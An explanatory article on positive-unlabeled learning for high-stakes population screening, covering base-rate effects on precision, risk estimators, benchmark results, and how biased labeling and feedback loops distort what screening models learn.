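# Positive-unlabeled learning and label contamination in high-stakes population screening

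## Screening a whole population from confirmed cases alone

A screening model is a statistical model that scores every member of a population for a given property and flags the people whose scores pass a chosen threshold. Security agencies use these models to look for militants, insurers to look for fraud, and health systems to look for undiagnosed disease. Depending on the field, a flagged person may face a blood test, an audit or surveillance.

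The developer of a screening model would ideally start with two groups of people, those known to have the property and those known to lack it. Usually only the first group exists. An agency may keep a list of known militants, but it has no list of people confirmed not to be militants. Courts convict people of fraud but don't certify that everyone else is honest. Bekker and Davis (2020) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that medical records list a patient's diagnoses but seldom the diseases the patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are also undiagnosed. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had the same problem with a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for examples of proteins that are not involved could only answer "all other proteins", and some of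 those belonged in the database.

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning means training a two-class model on confirmed positives and unlabeled examples, with no confirmed negatives. An unlabeled person may be a non-case or a case that nobody has found yet.

### An invented population

Take a population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 2,000 are true cases: they have the property, whether or not anyone knows it. The authorities have found 400 of them. These 400 are the confirmed cases, meaning people whom someone has labeled as having the property, rightly or wrongly (here, all rightly). The other 1,600 true cases sit in the unlabeled pool with 998,000 non-cases. A model scores everyone and flags 10,000 people, of whom 1,600 are true cases and 8,400 are not. (It is a coincidence that the unconfirmed cases and the flagged cases both number 1,600. The two groups overlap, but they are different groups.)

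| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (α) | Share of the population who are true cases; PU papers call it the class prior | 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2% |
| Label frequency (c) | Share of true cases that are confirmed | 400 / 2,000 = 20% |
| Recall (γ) | Share of true cases that the model flags; medicine calls it sensitivity | 1,600 / 2,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of non-cases that the model flags | 8,400 / 998,000 = 0.84% |
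| Flag rate (q) | Share of the whole population that the model flags | 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who are true cases; medicine calls it positive predictive value | 1,600 / 10,000 = 16% |

Someone running a real screen could count only the population, the 400 names on the list and the 10,000 flags. Every other figure in this table depends on knowing who the true cases are.

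The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The counts above give only one point on that curve, so they don't determine the AUC. But if the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC is about 0.99, which would be excellent for almost any screening tool.

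### Why most of the flags are wrong

So a model with an AUC of about 0.99 and a false positive rate under 1% is wrong about 84% of the people it flags. The reason is that the two error rates apply to groups of very different sizes. The 80% recall acts on 2,000 people and the 0.84% false positive rate acts on 998,000. Bayes' theorem puts this in one line:

precision = αγ / (αγ + (1 − α) × false positive rate) = 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0084) = 16%

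This may be easier to follow as odds. Non-cases outnumber cases by 499 to 1, and the model is about 95 times as likely to flag a given case as a given non-case (80% divided by 0.84%). Dividing 499 by 95 gives 5.25 wrong flags for every right one. To get to one wrong flag per right one with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.16%. Alternatively, the developer could use the same model where cases are common. In a million people with a prevalence of 10%, it would flag 80,000 true cases and about 7,600 non-cases, for a precision of 91%.

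The 16% also slightly overstates the share of flagged names that are new discoveries, since some of the cases were already confirmed. If the model catches confirmed and unconfirmed cases at the same rate, 320 of its 1,600 hits were already confirmed. That leaves 1,280 cases among the other 9,680 flagged names, or 13%.

Overall accuracy is no help here. The model classifies 99.1% of the population correctly. A model that flagged nobody would score 99.8%.

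The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used the same arithmetic to decide a real policy question about using lie-detector tests to screen staff with access to American national security secrets. One of its examples happens to have the same prevalence and recall as the invented population, with 20 serious violators among 10,000 employees and a threshold set to catch 16 of them. The committee assumed an AUC (which it called the accuracy index) of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraphs achieve in the field. Even so, the test would flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees, or 100 for each violator caught. That false positive rate of 16% is nineteen times that of the invented model.

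The committee then varied accuracy, threshold and prevalence, and found that prevalence mattered by far the most. Among 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the threshold. But among 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who fail the same test are innocent. A stricter threshold flags fewer loyal employees but misses more spies, and most of the people it flags are still innocent. In the National Research Council's figures, a lenient setting catches 8 of the 10 spies and flags 1,598 loyal employees. A strict one flags only 39 loyal employees and classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but it catches only 2 spies.

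People are bad at this calculation, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how the error affects people's reliance on AI advice, repeats the textbook example of breast cancer screening, where 80% sensitivity, a 10% false positive rate and 1% prevalence mean that only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Published evaluations often omit this percentage, the precision, which would expose the problem. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of pretrial risk tools, which score defendants awaiting trial, typically report AUC but rarely report precision at the thresholds in use. Readers can't work out precision from the AUC, which compares one case with one non-case regardless of how many of each there are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) also notes that precision changes with prevalence,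 unlike ROC summaries.

Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Picking people at random would give 0.2%, so cases are 80 times as common in the flagged group as in the population. If the next step is a cheap and accurate blood test, 10,000 tests to find 1,600 sick people looks like a good program. If it is dismissal or arrest, 8,400 of those 10,000 people are wrongly dismissed or arrested. The National Research Council made a similar distinction when it considered polygraph screening. It noted that medicine either uses far more accurate tests for rare conditions or has a better follow-up test for those who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the committee wanted a failed test to trigger a detailed investigation at most, and never to be grounds for action against an employee.

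### How PU learning differs from its neighbors

Ordinary supervised learning needs labeled examples of both classes. If a developer can get some real negatives, there is a strong case for using them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that standard supervised techniques then apply directly and can do much better than positive-unlabeled learning. In population screening, however, investigators have cleared only people they chose to examine, who may not resemble everyone else.

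Semi-supervised learning also uses an unlabeled pool, but it adds labeled examples of every class. A hospital would have these if, besides its confirmed cases, it had tested a few hundred patients and ruled the disease out.

One-class classification ignores the unlabeled pool. It learns what the confirmed cases look like and flags anyone who looks similar. Suppose most confirmed fraudsters file their claims at weekends. A one-class model can't distinguish whether this is a sign of fraud or a habit most people share. A PU method can use the unlabeled pool to compare the fraudsters' habits with the population's and discount the ones that everybody shares. Elkan and Noto also note that the one-class version of the support vector machine, a common type of classifier, is sensitive to tuning settings, and that they knew of no good way to choose them.

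### One sample or two

PU data can come about in two ways, and the difference affects the arithmetic.

In the one-sample setting (also called the single-training-set scenario), the data are a single sample of the population in which some cases are labeled. The invented population fits this setting because its 400 confirmed cases come out of the million, leaving 999,600 people in the unlabeled pool. The share of cases left in the pool is (1 − c)α / (1 − cα), or 0.16%, a little below the true prevalence of 0.2%. The gap grows as the authorities find more cases. If they had confirmed 80% of them, only 0.04% of the pool would be cases.

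In the two-sample setting (the case-control scenario), the positives and the unlabeled sample are drawn separately. A researcher might take 400 patients from a specialist clinic and a random sample of the population, without recording diagnoses for the second sample. Nobody has removed any cases from that sample, so its share of cases is the population's 0.2%, apart from chance variation.

A method derived for one setting can perform poorly in the other. Wang and colleagues found that two-sample methods do considerably worse on one-sample data unless someone corrects for the changed share of cases, and that earlier comparisons had mostly skipped this correction. The settings also differ in what a developer can learn from counts. In one sample, the labeled fraction of the population (400 in a million, or 0.04%) equals prevalence times label frequency, so knowing either gives the other. The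 count alone determines neither, because 400 labels could come from 2,000 cases with a fifth confirmed or 4,000 cases with a tenth confirmed. In two samples, a developer can't calculate even the product, because the ratio of positives to unlabeled people reflects only how many of each the researcher collected.

The two-sample version has the older literature. Economists studied it as the problem of "contaminated controls", in which a comparison group meant to contain only non-cases includes an unknown number of cases. Imbens and Lancaster (1993), in *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, gave the example of a researcher comparing a sample of unemployed people with a random sample from a source that did not record employment. They showed that relative probabilities can be estimated from such data. A screener could learn that people with a certain travel pattern are ten times as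 likely as average to be cases. Whether their probability of being a case is 2% or 0.2% depends on the prevalence, which has to come from outside the data unless the researcher assumes a particular mathematical form for the probabilities.

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, showed that learning from positive data is possible only if the learner also has information about the underlying distribution. A later paper by Denis and two colleagues, *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, gave a working algorithm but left open the case where one class is heavily under-represented, as in nearly every population screen. In 2002 Liu, Lee and colleagues, in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, addressed the practical task of finding documents on a topic in a mixed collection without labeled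 off-topic examples. Elkan and Noto then gave the one-sample setting the form that most later work uses, with one variable for whether a person is a case and another for whether the person has a label. Their results depend on the assumption, called "selected completely at random" (SCAR), that every true case had the same chance of being confirmed.

### Two kinds of contamination

Label contamination means either that true cases are hidden among the unlabeled or that non-cases are on the confirmed list. The 1,600 hidden cases in the invented population make up only 0.16% of the unlabeled pool, but a developer who treats the pool as negative gives the model the wrong label for 80% of all cases. Wrong names get onto the confirmed list through mistaken identity, false accusation or misdiagnosis, and the share of confirmed cases that are true cases is the purity of the list (β). Purity is 100%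 in the invented population, but would fall to 90% if 40 of the 400 confirmed names were wrong. Researchers developed PU learning to cope with hidden cases, and the standard theory assumes there are no wrong names. Bekker and Davis write this assumption as Pr(y = 1 | s = 1) = 1, meaning that anyone with a label is certainly a case, but intelligence lists, fraud findings and diagnosis codes don't guarantee that.

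## Training a model when everyone else is unlabeled

The simplest way to train on such data is to treat every unlabeled person as a non-case. In the invented population, the developer labels the 400 confirmed cases as 1 and the other 999,600 people as 0, then fits an ordinary classifier such as logistic regression. This naive method mislabels every hidden case. If SCAR holds, though, the model can still rank people correctly, and its probabilities are too low by a constant factor that the developer can remove.

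### What the naive model estimates

A classifier trained this way estimates the chance that a person is on the confirmed list, but the developer wants the chance that the person is a case. Elkan and Noto worked out how the two are related. Here x is a person's features, y = 1 if the person is a case, and s = 1 if the person is confirmed. The naive score is g(x) = P(s = 1 | x), and the target is P(y = 1 | x).

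1. Only cases get confirmed, so P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 and s = 1 | x).
2. By the product rule, this equals P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).
3. Under SCAR, the second factor is the same for every case, whatever the features. It is the label frequency, c.

Therefore g(x) = c × P(y = 1 | x), and dividing the naive score by c gives the probability of being a case. If investigators find some kinds of case more easily than others, step 3 does not hold and even the ranking can be wrong.

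Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so a developer who only wants the 10,000 highest-scoring people can use the naive scores as they are. But the naive scores are too low to use as probabilities. With c = 0.2, as in the invented population, a naive score of 0.1 means a true probability of 0.5. No naive score should exceed 0.2, because even someone who is certainly a case has only a one in five chance of being on the list. A developer who kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 would therefore flag nobody. The equivalent cut-off on the naive scores is 0.5c, or 0.1.

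This correction needs a value for c, which is as hard to get as the prevalence. It also needs naive scores that are real probabilities, so that about 10% of the people who score 0.1 are on the list. According to Elkan and Noto, logistic regression usually comes close to this, but decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines need a further adjustment. Even logistic regression doesn't fit exactly, because its curve rises toward 1 while the probability of being on the list levels off at c.

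In a small demonstration, Elkan and Noto drew 500 positive and 1,000 negative points from two overlapping normal distributions and labeled 20% of the positives. They trained one logistic regression on the full labels and another by the naive method, then divided the naive scores by an estimate of c, the fraction of positives that are labeled (0.193, against a true value of 0.2). The two decision boundaries looked different but agreed closely wherever both classes had many points.

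### Weighting each unlabeled person

Dividing by c repairs the scores after training. Elkan and Noto's other correction changes the training data instead. For each unlabeled person, it uses the naive score to calculate the probability that the person is a hidden case:

weight = (1 − c)/c × g(x)/(1 − g(x))

With c = 0.2 and a score of 0.1, the weight is 4 × 0.111 = 0.44. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 people who score 0.1, 50 are cases and 10 of those are confirmed, which leaves 40 cases among 90 unlabeled people, or 44%. The weight is a little below the 50% from the lemma because absence from the list is weak evidence that someone is not a case.

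The developer then enters each unlabeled person in the training data twice, once as a case and once as a non-case, and trains a second model. The two weights add up to 1 and depend on the person's score, so someone with a case weight of 0.44 has a non-case weight of 0.56. An unlabeled person who scores 0.001 has a case weight of only 0.004 and counts almost entirely as a non-case, while one who scores 0.2 counts fully as a case. Confirmed cases keep a weight of 1.

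Earlier methods treated every unlabeled example as a negative with the same reduced weight, which the developer had to find by trial and error. Elkan and Noto compared both of their corrections with the biased support vector machine, which works this way and was the best earlier method, on 2,453 confirmed and 4,906 unlabeled records from the protein database. They had already checked the unlabeled records by hand in earlier work and found 348 hidden positives, about 7%, so they could score each method against the truth. Both corrections did better than the biased support vector machine.

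### Picking reliable negatives first

Two-step methods are meant to recover the missing negative class. The developer first searches the unlabeled pool for people who are very unlikely to be cases, then trains an ordinary classifier on the confirmed cases and these "reliable negatives".

For the first step, Liu, Lee and colleagues, in their 2002 work on text, hid some of the known positives in the unlabeled pool as "spies" and checked how a first model scored them. In the invented population, a developer might hide 40 of the 400 confirmed cases. If 38 of the 40 score above some value, most of the unlabeled cases probably do too, and the developer can treat the people below that value as reliable negatives.

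The developer can do this without knowing c or the prevalence. Wang and colleagues add that such methods don't depend strictly on whether the data come as one sample or two. The methods' weakness, according to Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, is that they rely heavily on rules of thumb to find the negatives. Screening poses a further problem because the reliable negatives are the people who look least like cases. The second model therefore trains on few non-cases who resemble cases, and those are the people it is most likely to flag wrongly. Many newer methods make the first step less final by giving unlabeled examples provisional labels and revising them during training. *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives* combines this pseudo-labeling with the approach described next.

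### Estimating the error without any negatives

Most classifiers train by minimizing a risk, meaning the average loss over the population, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong or hesitant prediction. With both classes labeled, the risk is:

risk = α × (average loss on cases) + (1 − α) × (average loss on non-cases)

The second term looks impossible to calculate without non-cases. But the population is just a mixture of cases and non-cases. A developer can calculate the loss from treating everyone as a non-case, then subtract the part that comes from the cases, using the confirmed cases to estimate it. This gives the unbiased risk estimator, which Kiryo and colleagues credit to two earlier papers by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama:

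estimated risk = α × (loss on confirmed cases, treated as cases) + (loss on everyone, treated as non-cases) − α × (loss on confirmed cases, treated as non-cases)

We can check the formula on the invented population. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The model misses 20% of confirmed cases, so the first term is 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004. If everyone were a non-case, all 10,000 flags in the population of a million would be wrong, so the second term is 0.01. The third term, which is subtracted, is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016. The result is 0.0004 + 0.01 − 0.0016 = 0.0088, which matches the true error rate of 8,800 in a million (8,400 wrong flags and 400 missed cases). The developer needs no confirmed non-cases for this calculation, but does need the prevalence, α. If the developer wrongly took α to be 0.4%, the result would be 0.0076.

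### Stopping the estimate from going negative

The subtraction causes trouble when the model is flexible enough to memorize its training data. Together, the second and third terms estimate the loss on non-cases, which can't be negative, although an estimate from a finite sample can be. A model can lower this estimate by giving extreme scores to the particular people on the confirmed list, which makes the subtracted term larger without making the model any better at recognizing other cases.

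Kiryo and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that had to separate even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They gave it 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. The risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On new images, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 positives and 50 real negatives, but by the end it did worse.

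Their remedy was to put a floor under the part that should not be negative:

non-negative risk = α × (loss on confirmed cases, treated as cases) + max{0, (loss on everyone, treated as non-cases) − α × (loss on confirmed cases, treated as non-cases)}

Training uses small batches of data. When the part inside the braces goes negative for a batch, the algorithm adjusts the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing. With this change, the network had the lowest risk of the three on new images. In larger tests on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled positives, the non-negative version stopped the overfitting. It also beat ordinary supervised learning with a few hundred negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. Simple linear models usually don't overfit this way, so they don't need the floor.

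*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) found the same problem in ensembles of decision trees. On MNIST with a quadratic loss, the unbiased estimator gave an error of −0.47 in training and 0.49 in testing, compared with 0.00 and 0.04 with the floor. If about half of the images are positive, a model that flagged only the labeled images would get roughly −0.47 and 0.49. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a similar correction to a method for several classes of positives.

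The floor is less of a safeguard when cases are rare. Suppose a model memorizes the 400 confirmed names in the invented population and flags nobody else. Its unbiased risk is 0 + 0.0004 − 0.002 = −0.0016. The floor raises this to 0, the same value a perfect model gets. To tell the two models apart, the developer has to test them on confirmed cases kept out of training, which the memorizing model will miss.

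Overall error is a poor training target when cases are rare, because a model that flags nobody can have a lower error than a useful one. The developer has to either penalize missed cases much more than wrong flags or use the model only to rank people.

Kiryo and colleagues also tested their method with prevalence values from 20% too low to 20% too high. Understating prevalence did more harm than overstating it, and on one image dataset the value that was 20% too high worked best. They attribute this to a larger α triggering the floor more often, which prevents more overfitting. Those errors are small for population screening, where a developer could easily be wrong about prevalence by a factor of two or more.

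### When hidden cases matter

How much hidden cases disturb training depends mainly on their share of the unlabeled pool, which is easy to confuse with the share of all cases that are hidden. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022) recommends testing methods with different shares of the positives hidden, and provides datasets where that share ranges from 5% to 95%. In the invented population, 80% of cases are hidden, but they make up only 0.16% of the unlabeled pool.

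Suppose a pattern of behavior is r times as common among cases as among non-cases, with r = 100 for example. The naive method compares confirmed cases with the unlabeled pool, and hidden cases in the pool make the pattern look less distinctive than it is. If a fraction ρ of the pool are cases, the developer sees a ratio of r / (1 − ρ + ρr).

| True ratio, cases to non-cases | Seen when 0.16% of the pool are cases | Seen at 10% | Seen at 30% |
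|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 86 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 385 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

At 0.16% the ratios shrink somewhat, but a strong sign still looks much stronger than a weak one. At 30%, a pattern that is 1,000 times as common among cases looks only slightly stronger than one that is 10 times as common. By the lemma, the order is still right in principle, but with a few hundred confirmed cases, random noise would easily obscure such a small difference. The weights and risk estimators are useful in these conditions, for example in screening for a common disease that doctors often miss.

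When cases are rare, then, the contamination of the pool is a minor problem, and the naive method followed by division by c may be good enough. The developer's bigger problem is having 400 examples to learn from instead of 2,000, which no treatment of the pool fully makes up for.

A theoretical result points the same way. Kiryo and colleagues cite a proof that, for models that are not too flexible and for certain losses, the guarantee on PU learning's error is tighter than the guarantee for supervised learning whenever

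α/√(number of positives) + 1/√(number unlabeled) < (1 − α)/√(number of negatives)

With 400 positives, a million unlabeled people and a prevalence of 0.2%, the left side of the inequality is 0.0011. A developer would need about 820,000 confirmed non-cases before supervised learning had the better guarantee. The guarantees are upper limits on overall error, so actual results could differ a lot. The number is so large because a person drawn at random from this population is a non-case 99.8% of the time, and confirming this adds very little information. Confirmed non-cases would be more useful if investigators chose them from the people whom the model wrongly flags.

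### How the methods compare

Until recently, no one could reliably tell which PU method was best, because each paper used its own data and test procedure. Wang and colleagues tested 17 algorithms with the same procedure on four datasets: two of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. They made two versions of each dataset, with different classes as the positives. In the first version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the positives are airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. The second version, where the positives are birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks, is harder. They tried ten random settings for each algorithm on each of three data splits, and chose among the settings without using any negatives.

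No algorithm was the most accurate in every test. A corrected form of Dist-PU, a method from 2022, had the highest accuracy on the first version of CIFAR-10, at 87.1%. On the second version it reached 72.6%, while the most accurate method reached 79.1%. Some early and simple methods performed well. After Wang and colleagues corrected it for one-sample data, a form of the unbiased risk estimator published in 2015 came within about one percentage point of the highest accuracy on the first version.

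That correction made more difference than the choice among the better algorithms. The risk formulas above assume two-sample data. On one-sample data, where the confirmed cases have left the pool, they subtract too much. If half of a collection is positive and 30% of the positives carry labels, only 41% of the remaining pool is positive, but the formula still subtracts enough for 50%. Wang and colleagues' solution is to put the confirmed cases back into the pool when calculating the loss on everyone. Their results for three two-sample methods on one-sample data, in percent, show what this is worth:

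| Method and version of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator, first | 80.2 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Unbiased estimator, second | 66.2 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 85.2 |
| Non-negative estimator, first | 82.0 | 85.5 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Non-negative estimator, second | 74.3 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| Dist-PU, first | 81.6 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 94.9 |
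| Dist-PU, second | 73.5 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 80.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, although Dist-PU gained nothing on the second version. The non-negative estimator's accuracy rose while its AUC fell slightly, so the correction seems to have helped by moving the cut-off without improving the ranking. On the first version, its precision rose from 77% to 84% and its recall fell from 91% to 88%, so the uncorrected model had been flagging too many images. Without the correction, accuracy also fell as the number of labeled positives grew, because every extra label removes another positive from the pool.

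The same mistake would hardly matter in the invented population, where leaving the 400 confirmed cases out of the pool changes the estimated error rate from 0.88% to 0.85%.

A second benchmark, *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared at about the same time. It compares 18 methods on eight datasets, in 2,880 evaluations that vary the label frequency and the bias in which positives get labels. *PU-Bench* reports trade-offs between effectiveness and the computation required. Wang and colleagues object that it assumes the data used to choose settings has true labels, which a PU developer wouldn't have.

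### Newer methods and the gap in prevalence

In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) present PUICL, a model that developers can use without training it on their own data. It is a small transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) with about 1.2 million parameters. The researchers trained it once, on artificial PU datasets whose hidden labels they knew. A user gives it a table of labeled positives and unlabeled rows, and it returns a probability for each unlabeled row in a single pass. Each unlabeled row can influence the predictions for the others, because the make-up of the pool is also evidence.

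On 20 real tabular datasets converted to PU form, PUICL had an average AUC of 0.882, against 0.841 for the best of four other methods. Its accuracy was also higher, at 80.2% against 78.6%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, matched the best competitor's. PUICL assumes SCAR, and its training covered at most 20 features, a few hundred labeled positives and pools in which 10% to 90% of rows were positive. Liu, Chang and colleagues don't guarantee its performance under extreme imbalance.

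Their tests were even further from rare-case screening than those limits suggest. They took the larger class in each dataset as the positives and aimed for a pool that was half positive. Kiryo and colleagues' datasets were 40% to 50% positive, and about half of the test images in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments were positive. The invented population's prevalence of 0.2% is 250 times lower than 50%. Bekker and Davis had already complained that researchers mostly test PU methods on converted fully labeled datasets, and called for benchmarks from real PU problems. Some work addresses the imbalance. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, proposes a risk estimator for data with few positives.

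The most accurate result on the first version of CIFAR-10 shows how much the gap matters. Dist-PU had a recall of 92% and a precision of 84% when half the images were positive, which implies a false positive rate of about 17%. In a million people with 2,000 cases, a model with those error rates would flag about 1,830 cases and 173,000 non-cases, for a precision of 1%. A developer would raise the threshold to reduce the false positives. But a screen for rare cases uses only the top 1% of scores, and average accuracy and AUC on balanced data don't show which method ranks best there.

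## Which cases get confirmed, and what the model learns from it

The labeling mechanism is the process that determines which true cases are confirmed. It may involve patrols, tip-offs, audits or visits to a doctor, and it seldom gives every case the same chance of being confirmed. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that a diagnosis appears in a patient's record only if the patient sees a doctor, and that whether they do depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status. A model trained on confirmed cases therefore learns a mixture of who is likely to be a case and which cases are likely to be found.

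### What developers assume about the mechanism

Researchers describe the mechanism with the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that a case with features x becomes confirmed. Without SCAR, the naive score from the previous section is:

g(x) = e(x) × P(y = 1 | x)

SCAR is the special case in which e(x) equals c for every case.

The "selected at random" (SAR) assumption lets e(x) vary with any recorded feature, so selection is random only among cases with identical features. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of customer data, where very active users are more likely to get labels than less active ones. Under SAR, a developer who knows e(x) can train an unbiased model, but without e(x) even the ranking can be wrong. SAR fails when confirmation depends on something outside the data, such as whether a neighbor held a grudge. *Verifying the Selected Completely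 at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) states that modeling is then impossible until the missing features become available.

Under the probabilistic gap assumption, a special case of SAR, cases that resemble non-cases are less likely to be confirmed, so e(x) rises with the gap P(y = 1 | x) − P(y = 0 | x). Bekker and Davis give the example of diseases with few symptoms, which are harder to diagnose. The naive ranking stays correct because both factors in g(x) rise together. But suppose investigators confirm 40% of cases among people with a 90% probability of being a case, and only 10% among people with a 30% probability. The naive scores are then 0.36 and 0.03, so a threefold difference in risk becomes a twelvefold difference in score, and no single c can correct both scores.

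*Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (2018) uses the observable gap, calculated from naive scores, to label some of the unlabeled examples. A naive score cannot exceed the true probability, so anyone who scores above 0.5 is more likely than not to be a case. In a screen where investigators have found only a fifth of the cases, few people will score that high.

### Two groups with unequal confirmation

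The invented population consists of two groups of 500,000, each with 1,000 true cases. Investigators have confirmed 360 cases in group A and 40 in group B, perhaps because they have more informants in A. The overall label frequency is still 20%, but the propensity is 36% in group A and 4% in group B.

At equal true risk, the naive score is nine times higher in group A than in group B. Someone in A with a 10% probability of being a case gets the same score, 0.036, as someone in B with a 90% probability. An investigator working down the list would treat the two as equally urgent.

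Dividing by c = 0.2 doesn't help. It turns 360 confirmed cases into an estimate of 1,800 for group A and 40 into an estimate of 200 for group B. The total of 2,000 is correct, so a developer who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. Removing group membership from the data may not help either, if other features such as address or language reveal it.

The bias can also inflate the model's measured performance. Suppose the model flags 85% of the cases in group A and 35% of those in group B. A developer who measures recall on the confirmed cases finds that the model flagged 306 of 360 in A and 14 of 40 in B, for a recall of 80% (320 of 400). Across all cases, the model flags 850 in A and 350 in B, so true recall is 60% (1,200 of 2,000). If the model still flags 10,000 people, its precision is 12%, but a developer who combined the measured recall with the correct prevalence would calculate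 16%.

The probabilistic gap assumption does not hold in this example. It requires people at equal risk to have equal propensities, and here the propensities differ by a factor of nine.

### When flags feed the next list

An agency that uses a model usually investigates the people it flags, adds the cases it confirms to the list and trains the next model on the longer list. The model then influences its own training data. (Enforcement data often have this problem of selective labels, meaning outcomes known only for people whom someone chose to investigate.)

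Suppose investigators can confirm 100 new cases a year. If they divide their effort in proportion to the current list, they add 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B each year. The list stays 90% group A, although half of all cases are in B. If they instead look only in the higher-scoring group, the list has 860 names from A and 40 from B after five years, and the ninefold difference in scores has grown to more than twentyfold.

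*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proved with a mathematical model why this happens when police departments use discovered crime to decide where to send officers next. Officers return to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes Kristian Lum and William Isaac's work on PredPol, a widely used policing model that predicted crime hotspots in predominantly Black neighborhoods. Arrests there then became further training data.

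Ensign and Friedler found that crimes reported by residents, which come from outside the loop, can weaken the feedback but can't entirely remove it. In the invented population, suppose 20 of the 100 yearly confirmations come from tip-offs, split evenly between the groups, and the other 80 come from investigators who look only in group A. The list gains 90 names from A and 10 from B each year, so the imbalance stops growing but the list never approaches an even split. Ensign and Friedler also showed that changing the inputs to the policing system can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rate. One way would be to give discovered cases more weight where officers seldom look, provided that they look everywhere at least sometimes.

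The loop is much weaker if investigators can follow up every flag. With the recall figures above, and assuming they judge every case correctly, they would confirm 544 new cases in group A and 336 in group B. The list would then hold 904 names from group A and 376 from group B, a ratio of 2.4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. But 624 of the 720 cases still hidden would be in group B, and the agency would also have investigated thousands of non-cases.

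### Many explanations fit the same list

A developer who knew the propensities could easily correct the bias, but the developer can estimate only the product of propensity and risk from the data. A naive score of 0.036 could come from a 10% risk with a 36% propensity or a 90% risk with a 4% propensity.

The same is true of whole groups. Each row of this table would produce 360 confirmed cases in group A and 40 in group B:

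| Explanation | Cases in A | Share confirmed | Cases in B | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth in the example | 1,000 | 36% | 1,000 | 4% |
| SCAR | 1,800 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Investigators have nearly finished with A | 400 | 90% | 1,600 | 2.5% |

Each of the three rows has 2,000 cases in total, so even a developer who knew the overall prevalence exactly couldn't choose among them without learning more about how investigators work.

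*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) shows why more data of the same kind don't help separate risk from propensity. The likelihood, which measures how well a model explains the observed labels, contains risk and propensity only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the likelihood, and neither does swapping the two models.

Assuming that naive scores rank people correctly isn't enough to determine their risk either. In *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022), Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues constructed infinitely many solutions that satisfy this assumption. For any whole number N above 1, the risk can be g(x)^(1/N) and the propensity g(x)^((N−1)/N), because their product is always the naive score g(x). For a naive score of 0.01, N = 2 gives a risk of 10% and a propensity of 10%, while N = 4 gives a risk of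 32% and a propensity of 3%.

### Testing for SCAR

A developer might first want to know whether SCAR holds. If it does, the confirmed cases have the same mix of features as all cases. Teisseyre and colleagues turned this into a statistical test:

1. Train a naive model and build an approximate set of all cases, made up of the confirmed cases and the highest-scoring unlabeled people. In the invented population, this means 400 confirmed cases and the top 1,600 others.
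2. Give each member of this set an artificial label with probability c, here 20%, and measure how much the labeled members differ from the whole set.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times to learn how large a difference chance produces under SCAR.
4. Reject SCAR if the real confirmed cases differ more than nearly all of the artificial ones.

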